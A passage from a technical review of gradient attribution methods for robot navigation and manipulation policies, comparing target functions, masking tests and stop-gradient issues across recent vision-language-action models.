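$$\gamma_t \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\mu_T - \mu_t|}{0.25}\right)$$

If the current frame is at 0.8 and two earlier ones are at 0.75 and 0.2, the earlier frames get weights of 0.90 and 0.10. The weighted average of their word shares, $\bar p_T(i)$, then rescales the current frame's scores:

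$$\tilde M_T(i,j) = M_T(i,j)\,\big[0.7 + 0.3\,\bar p_T(i)\big]$$

The effect is mild because the shares add up to 1 over the whole instruction, which keeps the bracket close to 0.7 for most words in a long instruction. A last step filters out isolated bright patches, except those strongly tied to a particular word.

### Masking the selected action's evidence

To test the maps, Yao and colleagues hide the highlighted regions and measure how far the log-probability of the selected action $a^*$ falls:

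$$\Delta = \log q_{\text{clean}}(a^*) - \log q_{\text{masked}}(a^*)$$

Any masked image is unusual input for the model, so they subtract the average fall over several random masks. This correction is useful if the random masks resemble the real ones in size and shape, because a compact block and a scatter of small squares may disrupt the model in different ways.

The table shows their results for NaVILA on two sets of navigation instructions, R2R and RxR. RxR has longer routes and more detailed descriptions. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that covers objects relevant to the instruction.

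| Method | R2R: corrected fall (× 100) | R2R: precision (%) | RxR: corrected fall (× 100) | RxR: precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 9.12 | 21.13 | 7.04 |
| Token Activation Map | 14.92 | 7.13 | 23.32 | 6.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 35.91 | 27.83 | 28.62 |
| Yao and colleagues | 31.98 | 43.70 | 28.46 | 42.41 |

The paper presents the drops as percentages, but they are differences in log-probability. On R2R, a drop of 31.98 means that hiding the highlighted regions reduced the action's probability by about 1.38 times as large a factor as random masks did, compared with 1.19 times for Grad-CAM. On RxR, the corresponding ratios are 1.33 and 1.32, too close to show that either method is better.

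Most of the lead on R2R comes from the basic formula. Without the stage weighting or the filter, this formula scored 26.61, with a precision of 41.80 per cent. Adding only the stage weighting raised the score to 27.81, and adding only the filter raised it to 30.82.

Like other masking tests, this one favours maps of the quantity it measures, because gradient times input on $\log p(a^*)$ already estimates how much hiding each input would lower $\log p(a^*)$. The three-input household robot, which went forward when the expert picked up the mug, shows what happens when a map's target differs from the quantity tested. For each map, the table shows the fall from hiding the highest-ranked input minus the average fall from hiding each of the three inputs. This average is used instead of random masks.

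| Map | Input hidden | Test on Forward | Test on Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward's logit | Previous action | 1.06 | −1.10 |
| Pick's logit | Mug | −0.57 | 0.77 |

Each map passes the test for its own action and fails the test for the other, though both describe the policy correctly. Yao and colleagues adapted every method to the same selected action, so such a mismatch doesn't explain their lead over Grad-CAM, but it would matter in a comparison with maps of the whole sentence. Bousselham and colleagues use a masking test that would suit those maps better, because it tracks perplexity (the exponential of the negative average log-probability) over all the words of the correct answer.

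The effect on the next action is also a poor predictor of whether the robot arrives. Makowski and colleagues blurred an increasing share of the older images in the models' memory. The next action of one model, AwareVLN, was less sensitive to this than NaVILA's, but with 90 per cent of those images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate fell from 58.2 to 15.7 per cent. Another model, CorrectNav, was strongly affected at individual steps but still completed 35.8 per cent of its routes, down from 56.0.

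Hiding inputs also can't show whether the highlighted ones would be enough alone. Kim and Park, who measure a robot arm's task success, ran the reverse test, keeping only the highest-ranked inputs and scoring how much success this restored. Their ranking scored only 0.104, far below its score for hiding those inputs.

### The whole sequence and the executed path

Makowski and colleagues keep the generated text fixed and apply integrated gradients to

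$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

They compare the result with the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), a perturbation method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, developed for robot arms. ISS defines an input's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after the input is replaced, summed over the steps of an expert's trajectory. Testing every input separately would be slow, so in practice they blur random parts of the image 100 times, record the squared change in the predicted action, and average the changes for each patch over the masks that hid it.

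The shortcut is valid if the actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$, because the divergence between two such distributions with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ is

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\lVert \mu - \mu' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Zhang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when several quite different actions are plausible. It is also slow, taking 5.18 seconds per explanation compared with 0.079 seconds for one prediction. Like the squared change in an Atari agent's logits, the score shows how much a region matters but not which action it makes more likely.

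For navigation, Makowski and colleagues replace the squared change in the action with the change in the robot's path, both in position and in direction. So the two methods they compare also have different targets. The path-based score doesn't depend on formatting words or on different wordings of the same movement. It also misses changes in confidence that leave the movement unchanged. If blurring a door lowers the probability of moving forward from 0.9 to 0.6, the robot still moves forward and the door scores zero, whereas the log-probability would fall. When they deleted words from the instruction, 48 per cent of AwareVLN's cases scored zero, compared with 3 per cent of NaVILA's. They take AwareVLN's zeros as a sign of robustness, but the deletions may still have lowered the probability of its chosen actions.

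The sequence target has its own problems with two of the models. AwareVLN writes reasoning before its action in about 12 per cent of calls, and an average that includes those words may explain the reasoning more than the movement. DualVLN passes its output to a separate network that generates the path, so the probability of its text leaves out the last stage of the decision.

For the comparison, the researchers marked the image regions that mattered for the next action at each of 200 decision points. The table shows the fraction of each map's highest-ranked pixels that fell inside those regions.

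| Model | ISS, top 1% | Integrated gradients, top 1% | ISS, top 10% | Integrated gradients, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Makowski and colleagues conclude that ISS agrees better with the annotations, and suggest that gradients may weaken over the long path back from the output to the pixels. For NaVILA, however, integrated gradients did slightly better at the top 10, 30 and 50 per cent.

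If the gradient faded uniformly, the ranking of the pixels wouldn't change, so it would have to fade unevenly or be lost in numerical noise to lower these figures. As written, their formula also stops at the token embeddings, so the gradient's path is shorter than the explanation implies. The choice of target could account for part of the gap, since an average over tokens mixes the reasons for the distance with the reasons for the action. Repeating the test with only the log-probability of the action word would help separate these explanations.

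### What overlap with annotations measures

A map can have low precision because it is wrong, or because it correctly shows a policy relying on the background. Yao and colleagues use overlap to judge the map, while Zhang and colleagues use it to judge the policy. Zhang's group measured how much of the highest-ranked tenth of an ISS map lay on background and distractors, and found that this share had a correlation of −0.77 with success across 41 simulated tasks. This was the strongest result from the five cut-offs they tried. Makowski and colleagues use the same figures for both purposes, concluding that ISS is the better method and that the policies respond about as much to irrelevant cues as to relevant ones. The second conclusion depends on the maps being right.

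The two navigation studies report similar precision for NaVILA, roughly 0.4 to 0.5, but they measure it against different references. Yao and colleagues weight each object category by its similarity to the instruction, computed with the image-and-text model CLIP, and use no human annotations of the decision. Because they compare each category with the whole instruction, a pool table still counts as relevant after the robot has passed it, although their stage weighting is meant to suppress such landmarks. Open floor may count for little if the instruction doesn't mention it, even when it is the reason the robot can go forward.

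Li and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model. They avoid masking tests because hiding part of an image can change the generated text. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the selected action fixed.

Yao and colleagues also consider it a flaw if a method's explanations barely change as the robot moves through the instruction. They measured the divergence between word scores at different steps, which was 0.33 for their method and 0.02 for the Token Activation Map. But when Makowski and colleagues replaced parts of the instruction with antonyms, NaVILA's actions changed mainly near the start of the route, and its later actions seemed to depend more on visual input. If so, a faithful method might produce word scores that change little over NaVILA's later steps.

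## Continuous actions: robot arms with no list of options

A navigation model that writes "75 cm" as text still chooses among tokens, but many robot-arm policies output numbers directly. An action may specify how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to rotate it and whether to close it. Many policies predict an action chunk, a series of actions for the next few moments. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) describes a two-armed robot policy whose chunks each cover 30 steps and contain 1,800 numbers.

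If a policy tells the arm to move 3 cm to the right and 4 cm forward, it has no logit for that movement or for the ones it didn't make. Anyone who wants to explain the chosen action first has to turn that action into a single number.

### From a movement to a number

Suppose the action is (3, 4) and two inputs affect it. Increasing the mug's position changes the action at a rate of (−4, 3), which turns the movement to the left. Increasing the free space ahead changes the action at a rate of (0.3, 0.4), which makes the movement longer without turning it.

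| Target or measure | Mug's position | Free space |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways coordinate | −4 | 0.3 |
| Forward coordinate | 3 | 0.4 |
| Sum of the coordinates | −1 | 0.7 |
| Length of the action | 0 | 0.5 |
| Projection on the direction (−0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 0 |
| Norm of the gradients over coordinates | 5 | 0.5 |

A single coordinate is the easiest target to interpret, since its gradient shows what moves the arm sideways or forward. *Habitat 2.0* (2021) uses this target for simulated robots that pick up objects. It computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each of four action values (three displacements and a grab), then averages the three displacement maps. The maps highlight the joints of the robot's arm. *Habitat 2.0* interprets this as a sign that the policy has learned to track its arm, but cautions against drawing firm conclusions from saliency maps.

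Grad-CAM's ReLU step removes negative values, which suits a class score better than a coordinate. A negative value for "dog" is evidence against a dog, but a negative value for sideways movement may just mean "left". ReLU would then delete regions that shift the movement to the left, and if the axis were reversed, it would keep those regions and delete the ones that shift it to the right. Taking absolute values instead avoids this problem.

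To ask why the arm passed to the right of a bottle instead of the left, one can project the action onto the difference between the two movements and use that projection as a contrast target.

Likelihood works less well. The policy in *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) predicts the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$ and samples its action $a$ from it. Ignoring the limits on the action's range, the log-density has the gradient

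$$\nabla_x \log p(a) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_j (a_j - \mu_j)\,\nabla_x \mu_j$$

If $a$ is the expert's action, this is the squared-error target of Lee and colleagues, up to scale. If $a$ is the policy's own action, the output weights are proportional to random sampling error. For example, when the policy samples (3.1, 3.8) from a mean of (3, 4), the weights are proportional to 0.1 and −0.2. When it acts on the mean, they are zero. The log-probability of a discrete action doesn't have this problem.

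### STAR and the length of the action

*STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects the action onto its own direction. The method modifies a trained vision-language-action model at run time. Such a model is a robot policy built on a language model that accepts images. STAR mixes the updates of the network's late layers with those of the layers before them, so that information about the object the robot should handle is less likely to fade.

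To check whether the actions then depend more on that object, Zhao and colleagues compute gradients for the model π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They average the $K$ actions of a chunk and multiply the average by its own direction:

$$u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k, \qquad s = u^\top\, \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here sg tells the software to treat the direction as a constant, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They differentiate $s$ with respect to the image, take the gradient's magnitude $g(p)$ at each pixel, and report the share that falls on the task object:

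$$S = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} g(p)}{\sum_{p \in \text{image}} g(p)}$$

For the action (3, 4), the fixed direction is (0.6, 0.8), and these are the output weights. Apart from $\epsilon$, the result is the gradient of the action's length:

$$\nabla_x s = \sum_j \frac{u_j}{\lVert u\rVert}\,\nabla_x u_j = \nabla_x \lVert u\rVert$$

Holding the direction constant does not change the gradient of the projection, because a direction can only change at right angles to itself.

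The score measures how strongly each region affects the length of the average movement, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as measuring how each region supports the selected action. The mug scores $0.6 \times (-4) + 0.8 \times 3 = 0$, even though raising its input by 0.1 turns the movement by about 6 degrees while lengthening it by only 0.5 per cent. When an arm reaches for a mug, one usually wants to explain the direction. For an action with seven numbers, a small change in one direction alters the length, while small changes in the other six leave it almost unchanged.

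Averaging the chunk removes more information. If the gripper moves down 2 cm and back up 2 cm within one chunk, the average vertical movement is zero, and an input that lengthened both movements equally would score zero. The average may also include actions the robot never carries out, because in these tests π0.5 executes only five actions before it predicts a new chunk.

### Centimetres, radians and grippers

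The length of an action also depends on its units. Suppose the gripper moves 3 cm and rotates 0.1 radians, and an input adds movement at a rate of 1 cm and rotation at a rate of 0.1 radians per unit of input. The table shows how much of the input's score comes from rotation.

| Units of movement and rotation | Part due to rotation (%) |
|---|---|
| Centimetres and radians | 0.3 |
| Metres and radians | 97 |
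| Units of 5 cm and 0.5 radians | 25 |

The robot does the same thing in each row. *From Pixels to Actions* expresses gripper movements in centimetres and radians, and *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) uses the units in the last row.

The latter policy also represents the gripper command as −1 or +1. A 1 cm arm movement is only 0.2 units, so the gripper output gets five times the weight of the movement, and a map of the action's length would mostly concern the gripper. Length is also a problem for absolute joint angles, which *From Pixels to Actions* includes in its chunks, because it depends on which pose the designers defined as zero.

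Policy designers face a similar choice in training. *From Pixels to Actions* gives the error in gripper motion twice the weight of the errors in arm joints, hand joints and body movement. For attribution, a separate map for each of these groups is safer, because no single conversion between centimetres and radians suits every task.

### Gradient share, masking and attention in STAR

STAR increased the share of the gradient on the task object in all five LIBERO-PRO test sets, but π0.5's success rates changed less consistently.

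| What the test set changes | Success without STAR (%) | Success with STAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Appearance of objects | 66.2 | 67.0 |
| Placement of objects | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| The task itself | 6.8 | 18.8 |
| Surroundings | 65.8 | 65.0 |

With 500 episodes per set, only the 12-point gain on changed tasks is clearly larger than chance variation. So a higher gradient share on the object did not reliably come with better performance.

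Zhao and colleagues also ran a masking test. They replaced the object's pixels with the image's mean colour and measured how far the internal features $h$ from which the model computes its actions moved, relative to their size:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{masked}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{original}} \rVert}$$

At layer 18, STAR raised this score from 0.056 to 0.087. The controls masked either a patch of background of similar area or the same number of scattered pixels. Without STAR, masking the object had 1.81 times the effect of the stronger control, compared with 1.98 times with STAR.

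These ratios imply that the control score also rose, from about 0.031 to 0.044, an increase of 42 per cent compared with 55 per cent for the object. Most of STAR's effect on this measure is therefore greater sensitivity to masking in general, with a small extra gain for the object.

The masking score registers inputs that only steer, because it counts changes in every direction. However, it measures changes in internal features, some of which may have little influence on the final action. Masking the object and recording the change in each coordinate of the predicted chunk would measure the effect on the action directly.

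With STAR, the share of attention on the object stayed close to its original level, and the attention maps at layers 13, 16 and 18 looked like those without it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the intervention does not show up in attention. This is reasonable, because attention weights involve no target function and can stay the same while the image's effect on the action changes.

The choice of region matters as much as the choice of target. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pick up an object and put it in a container. When they added three objects of the same colour as the right one, the policy picked up the right object in only 39.2 per cent of trials, but it still placed 95.5 per cent of the objects it had lifted. With two extra containers of the same shape, picking success stayed at 97.5 per cent but placement success fell to 33.9 per cent.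 During placement, a large gradient share on the object alone would therefore be a poor sign of good grounding.

A policy may also go for the wrong object. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to request a different object in the same scene. The policy π0.5 went for the original object in 86.5 per cent of trials and the new one in 13.0 per cent. A map that gave the requested object little attribution could accurately reflect this behaviour.

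### Grad-CAM on "the predicted action"

*Look Before Acting* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also investigates whether visual information fades in the late layers. It compares three models on 1,500 recorded robot trajectories from the BridgeV2 dataset. OpenVLA divides continuous actions into discrete tokens, π0 generates a chunk of actions by flow matching, and QwenVLA-OFT, the paper's own baseline, predicts the action's values directly.

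The paper applies Grad-CAM to the image tokens at each layer "with respect to the predicted action", but does not state which number it differentiates. For OpenVLA, it could be a token's logit. For π0, it could be a coordinate of the finished chunk or the output of one generation step. For QwenVLA-OFT, it could be a coordinate of the action vector, the sum of its coordinates or the vector's length. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the three sets of maps measure the same thing.

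In all three models, the maps were concentrated on the robot arm and the object in the early layers and became diffuse in the later ones. Luo and colleagues checked this by setting the image tokens for the arm, the object and the contact area to zero in one layer at a time. They measured the mean squared error between the predicted action and the expert's. Masking increased the error substantially in early layers but hardly affected it in the deepest ones.

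The map and the test have different targets, because the map concerns the policy's action and the test concerns its distance from the expert's. Suppose the policy moves the gripper 1 cm too far to the right and, after masking, 1 cm too far to the left. The error is the same, although the masked region shifted the action by 2 cm. If $a$ is the original prediction, $a'$ the prediction after masking and $a^*$ the expert's action, then

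$$\lVert a' - a^*\rVert^2 - \lVert a - a^*\rVert^2 = \lVert a' - a\rVert^2 + 2\,(a' - a)\cdot(a - a^*)$$

The first term on the right is the squared change in the action, which is what a test of these maps should measure. The second term averages out over many trajectories if masking is as likely to push the action towards the expert's as away from it. The mismatch is therefore a bigger problem for a single image than for an average over 1,500 trajectories. Comparing $a'$ with $a$ directly would avoid the mismatch and work without an expert.

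A more serious difficulty is that some fading is inevitable. QwenVLA-OFT computes the action from only the action tokens that leave the last layer. The image tokens that leave that layer cannot affect the action, so their gradient is exactly zero for any target function, and masking them there has no effect. By then the action tokens may already contain the visual information they need, so a diffuse late map is weak evidence that the action no longer depends on the image.

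Zhao and colleagues' masking test avoids this problem because it hides the object in the input image and tracks the effect through the action features. The effect increased up to the middle layers of π0.5 and then fell. This is better evidence of fading, although the relative score would also fall if the features grew in size from layer to layer.

Luo and colleagues' remedy also lends some support to their explanation. Their baseline succeeded in 65.5 per cent of trials on four simulated tasks. Adding features from a second image network at the input raised this to 73 per cent. Filtering out less relevant regions and sharing the features with the deep layers raised it to 88 per cent. This suggests that giving the deep layers visual detail helps, whatever the Grad-CAM maps represent.

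### Policies that start from noise

π0 and π0.5 add a further choice of target, because they produce their actions in several steps. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) describes an earlier version of the idea: the network starts from random noise and repeatedly subtracts the noise it predicts, until a sequence of actions remains. In flow matching, the network instead predicts a velocity $v$ that moves the noise towards an action. Each of $N$ steps updates the partly finished chunk $A$:

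$$A \leftarrow A + \frac{1}{N}\,v(A, \tau, x)$$

The time $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1, and $A$ starts as a noise sample $\epsilon$. *FASTER* (2026) gives 10 as a typical number of steps. The main candidates for a target are:

| Target | What its gradient concerns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final action, noise held fixed | The movement that this noise sample leads to | A backward pass through all steps |
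| Output of one step | The next change to a partly finished action | A backward pass through one step |
| Training loss, averaged over noise | The fit to a demonstrated action | One pass per noise sample, and a demonstration |
| Log-density of the action | How likely the movement is among all possible ones | All steps, plus the divergence of $v$ |

The first two still need output weights.

A policy with one input and one output shows how the targets differ. Suppose it has learned that the right action equals the mug's position $x$, so its velocity is $(x - A)/(1 - \tau)$. The mug is at 1 and the expert's action was also 1.

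| Target function | Gradient if the noise is 0 | Gradient if the noise is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final action | 1 | 1 |
| Velocity at the first step | 1 | 1 |
| Half the squared velocity at the first step | 1 | −1 |
| Training loss | 0 | 0 |

The final action is the closest equivalent of the chosen action in earlier sections. With the noise held fixed, the policy is an ordinary function of its inputs, and the gradient shows what would change this particular movement. The computation is manageable. *DiffGR00T* (2026) cites VITA, a training method that differentiates a loss through all the steps of the flow, and Q-VGM, one that avoids doing so. STAR's formula also starts from the finished chunk, but it doesn't specify how many steps the gradient passes through or whether the runs with and without STAR used the same noise.

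Fixing the noise hides the choice between strategies. If some noise samples take the arm to the left of a bottle and others to the right, the gradient for a sample that goes left shows which inputs adjust its path, but not why it went left. Averaging the actions over samples would be worse, because left and right would cancel. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) grouped 40 successful trajectories for each of several simulated kitchen tasks and found an average of 2.8 distinct strategies per task for an ordinary diffusion policy. To measure how an input affects the choice of strategy, one could hide it and count how many noise samples switch.

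*Act to See, See to Act* also uses the output of a single step. It multiplies the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to the observation's features by the predicted noise, which gives the gradient of half the noise's squared length, a target much like STAR's. The method uses this gradient to adjust the features while the policy generates an action. On Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, success rose from 87 to 93 per cent with the full method. However, the gradient would be hard to interpret as an attribution. In the one-input example, the corresponding gradient changes sign with the noise sample, although the mug affects the action in the same way each time.

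The choice of step also matters. *StairVLA* (2026) reports that π0's attention to the image increases near the end of the process, while in GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA, attention shifts towards the partly finished action. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instructions, the effect on intermediate action predictions generally grew in later steps. Maps from the first and last steps may therefore differ even when they explain the same movement.

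The log-density would cover the choice between strategies, but these policies don't compute it. According to *JKO-GRPO* (2026), computing it requires integrating the divergence of the velocity (the sum of each output's derivative with respect to its own coordinate) along the whole path from noise to action. An attribution would then have to differentiate that integral. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which traces a robot's performance back to its training demonstrations, discusses the training loss as a substitute. The loss is related to a lower bound on the log-density, but the substitution assumes that the two gradients point the same way.

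In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used the training loss as the target for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", and asked which layers of the action module carried the effect. For each layer, they multiplied the difference between the original and altered activations by the loss gradient. The product estimates how much restoring the original activations would change the loss.

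The demonstration stays the same when the instruction changes, so a policy that correctly obeyed the new instruction would have a higher loss. The target can therefore show that a layer responds to the instruction, but not whether the response is correct.

Wulff and Cangelosi then replaced the activations in a selection of layers and compared the actual change in the loss with the gradient's estimate. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. When they swapped directions in the instructions for π0.5, the estimates for four layers had the wrong sign and were far too small. They were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the actual changes were between −0.05 and −0.35.

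They suggest that π0.5's response to these changes is strongly nonlinear. The flatness of a squared loss near its minimum may contribute but can't be the whole explanation, because the same loss worked well for GR00T N1.7. STAR's maps also rely on gradients through π0.5. This result doesn't refute those maps, because they use a different target and differentiate with respect to pixels, but it is a good reason to compare the maps with the change in the action when the object is hidden.

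## Where the gradient cannot reach the inputs

Gradient attribution needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the policy's output to its inputs, whichever target function is used. If the chain breaks, the backward pass returns an error or a zero. The zero is more dangerous because it looks like evidence that the policy ignores the input.

Some breaks in the gradient come from the software and others from the policy. Changing the input can show which kind a break is. If brightening a few pixels changes the action scores but those pixels have a gradient of zero, the software has dropped a derivative that exists, and a programmer can restore it. If small changes do nothing and a larger one has a sudden effect, the policy contains a discontinuous step, such as picking the highest-scoring option, and the true derivative is zero.

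### Frozen encoders and saved features

Baseline, MOCA and E.T. process each camera image with a ResNet, an image network whose weights stay frozen while the policy learns. Freezing only stops the optimiser from changing the weights. The features still depend smoothly on the pixels, so the chain rule still applies, and Jain and colleagues made their region map for Baseline through a frozen ResNet-18. However, programmers often switch off gradient recording for the frozen part to save memory, which stops the gradient from reaching the pixels, so it is worth checking whether the code does this.

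When a policy loads saved image features from disk, its gradient stops at those features and cannot reach the pixels. The full ALFRED download includes ResNet features for every frame so that researchers can train a policy without running the image network. For Baseline, these features are 512 grids of 7 by 7 numbers.

The remedy is to load the image that produced the saved features and run the encoder on it again. According to the dataset's help page, the saved features also cover filler frames between actions and end with ten copies of the last frame, so a feature's position in the file is not its step number. Pashevich and colleagues warn that the dataset's compressed JPG images differ from those the simulator renders during evaluation. It is therefore worth comparing the recomputed features with the saved ones before trusting a map.

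Grad-CAM doesn't need the pixels, because it stops at a late convolutional layer. It can use the saved grids directly, though its map then has only 49 cells.

### Words, past actions and detected objects

For words and the previous action, the gradient stops at the embedding. Gradient times input then compares the embedding with a list of zeros, which stands for no action in particular. It is more informative to estimate the effect of swapping action $a$ for another action $b$:

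$$\Delta F \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_e F$$

Here $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the two embeddings. One backward pass gives this estimate for all 12 alternatives to the previous action, while computing the exact changes takes 12 forward passes. When the vocabulary has thousands of words, the estimate can narrow down which swaps to test.

Object detectors similarly break the gradient's path to the pixels if they pass on only labels. HiTUT represents each detected object by a label and a bounding box. The gradient can show that a detected mug matters to the action, but not which pixels led the detector to label it a mug. The box coordinates vary with the pixels, but their derivatives would mostly show which pixels move the edges of the box.

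Nguyen and colleagues' policy for ALFRED also relies on a detector, but it receives visual features for each object and multiplies them by the detector's confidence. The features and the confidence both vary smoothly with the image, so the gradient can continue to the pixels, but the detector still makes a yes-or-no decision about which objects to keep.

### Choices between a planner and a controller

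The same policy follows its step-by-step instructions one at a time, moving on to the next when its most likely action is a special COMPLETE action. Until then, the gradient with respect to later instructions is exactly zero. An attribution can therefore show how the agent follows "wash the mug in the sink", but not why it started on that instruction. To explain the switch, one has to use the score of COMPLETE as the target at the step where the switch happened.

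Many robot models also generate intermediate text. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes systems that pass predictions from one model to another, and cites Gemini Robotics 1.5, which alternates between written reasoning and actions. Choosing each word in that text is another step with no useful derivative.

If the robot writes "the mug is on the left" and then moves left, the movement may depend almost entirely on the word "left". With the text held fixed, the gradient of the movement gives the mug's pixels little attribution, because it includes only the image's direct influence on the movement. A second attribution, with the log-probability of "left" as the target, would show the mug's role. 3D-VLA, also mentioned in the survey, generates images of the goal instead of text. Images can vary continuously, so the gradient could still reach the inputs, but the backward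 pass would have to go through the image generator.

Another option is to replace the hard choice with a soft one. Suppose a planner chooses between the sub-goals "go to the mug", with a logit of $2x$, and "go to the sink", with a logit of 1, where $x = 1$ means that a mug is visible. The controller's score for turning left is 3 if the sub-goal is the mug and −1 if it is the sink. A soft version averages the two scores, weighted by the planner's probabilities. The second column shows the results with both planner logits multiplied by 5, which makes the planner more confident without changing its choices.

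| Method | Original planner | More confident planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient for $x$ | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with a soft choice | 1.57 | 0.27 |
| Fall in the score when the mug is hidden | 4 | 4 |

The soft gradient shows that the mug matters, but it shrinks as the planner becomes more confident, as the gradient of any probability does. It also explains a different policy, whose controller receives a blend of two sub-goals. With the original planner, that policy would give turning left a score of 1.92 instead of 3.

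A straight-through gradient keeps the real choice in the forward pass and uses the soft choice's derivative in the backward pass. The score for turning left is then correct, and in this example the gradient is again 1.57. But 1.57 isn't the derivative of the policy that produced the score, so it needs to be checked with a masking test.

### Actions whose scores were never computed

Jain and colleagues' concern about backward passes from every action applies to a policy that decides in stages and never computes the scores on the branches it didn't take. An ordinary softmax needs all the logits anyway, so the concern doesn't apply there.

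HiTUT is such a policy. While it is navigating towards a mug, it doesn't compute a score for picking the mug up.

The three-action household robot shows what this does to an attribution. Suppose the robot first decides between moving and handling an object, and only then chooses between Forward and Stop. The probability of moving is 0.755, and the probability of Forward given that it moves is 0.881. Their product is 0.665, as before. For a first-stage choice $g$ and an action $a$:

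$$\log p(g, a) = \log p(g) + \log p(a \mid g)$$

The gradients add up in the same way:

| Target function | Mug visible | Word "pick" | Previous action Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of moving | −0.245 | −0.122 | 0.554 |
| Log-probability of Forward, given moving | 0 | 0 | 0.238 |
| Log-probability of Forward overall | −0.245 | −0.122 | 0.792 |

If the target covers only the second stage, the mug and the word "pick" appear to have no effect, because their influence was in the first stage, where picking competed with moving. The score for the previous action is also much smaller, partly because the robot is more confident once it has fewer options. A similar effect may contribute to the low overall attributions Jain and colleagues found for HiTUT, if their target was the probability of an action within its current branch.

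To examine why HiTUT moved instead of picking something up, one can run the branch it skipped, with "pick up the mug" as the sub-goal. The two actions can then be compared using log-probabilities that include the planner's choice. Raw logits are not comparable across branches because each branch has its own softmax and its own arbitrary shift. The comparison requires an extra forward pass, and the planner's score may date from several steps earlier, when HiTUT chose its current sub-goal.

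Policies that output actions as tokens have the same gap. The simplest scheme in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) turns each coordinate of each action in a chunk into one token. The scores for the second token depend on the first, so comparing two movements that start with different tokens requires running the model again with the alternative tokens as input.

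FAST converts each action coordinate's path over time into frequencies before turning it into tokens. This reduces the number of tokens, but each token no longer corresponds to a single moment of the movement. A token's logit is therefore a poor target for explaining, for example, when the gripper closes.

### Stop-gradients in robot models

Many robot models combine a large vision-language model, the backbone, with a smaller network called an action expert that generates the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert receives the observation only through the backbone. If the gradient is cut between the two networks, it therefore cannot flow from the action back to the image or the instruction.

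Driess and colleagues introduced such a cut on purpose. They found that gradients from a newly added action expert can damage what the backbone already knows, and make the robot worse at following instructions. Their method, knowledge insulation, trains the backbone to predict actions as tokens and blocks the gradients from the expert. With backbone keys $K_b$ and values $V_b$, and queries $Q_a$ and values $V_a$ from the expert, its attention layers compute

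$$P_{ab} \propto \exp\!\big(Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^\top\big), \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a$$

$P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the expert's attention to the backbone's tokens and to its own tokens, $E_a$ is the result, and sg is the same stop-gradient as in STAR's formula. *FineART* (2026), which trains a two-armed robot this way, shows that the gradient of the action loss with respect to the backbone's weights is zero. By the same reasoning, any target computed from the continuous action has zero gradient with respect to every pixel and word.

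An insulated backbone learns from its own loss but blocks the expert's gradients. Freezing the backbone stops it from learning, but gradients still pass through it to the pixels. Driess and colleagues also tried freezing, and the policy scored 0 per cent on folding shirts because the backbone's existing features were not good enough for control.

For attribution, one can delete the stop-gradients, which leaves the robot's actions unchanged and lets the backward pass reach the inputs. *LabVLA* (2026), which presents a model for laboratory robots, likewise describes knowledge insulation as a training-time mechanism. Zhao and colleagues could compute pixel gradients for π0.5 in their STAR experiments only because gradients could flow through at least part of the path to the inputs.

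A complete attribution map requires removing the stop-gradients on both the keys and the values. If a programmer removes only the one on the values, the map will no longer be blank and may look reasonable, but it will omit how the image affects the expert's attention weights. Attribution is also easy to misread when a model feeds the robot's joint positions directly to the expert, because with both stop-gradients in place those positions get all the attribution.

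Differentiating the backbone's own action tokens would avoid changing the code, since their gradients reach the pixels. In the model of Driess and colleagues, however, the robot carries out the continuous actions, and the discrete tokens are a second prediction from the same features. The tokens and the continuous actions cannot attend to each other, and the two predictions can differ.

*From Pixels to Actions* presents NEO-VLA, a current robot policy without this cut. Its action loss updates both the backbone and the expert during full fine-tuning, so the training code must already carry gradients from the action into the backbone. A small convolutional layer, rather than a separate image encoder, turns each 32 by 32 block of pixels into a token, so the same backward pass can continue to the pixels.

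### Cached context

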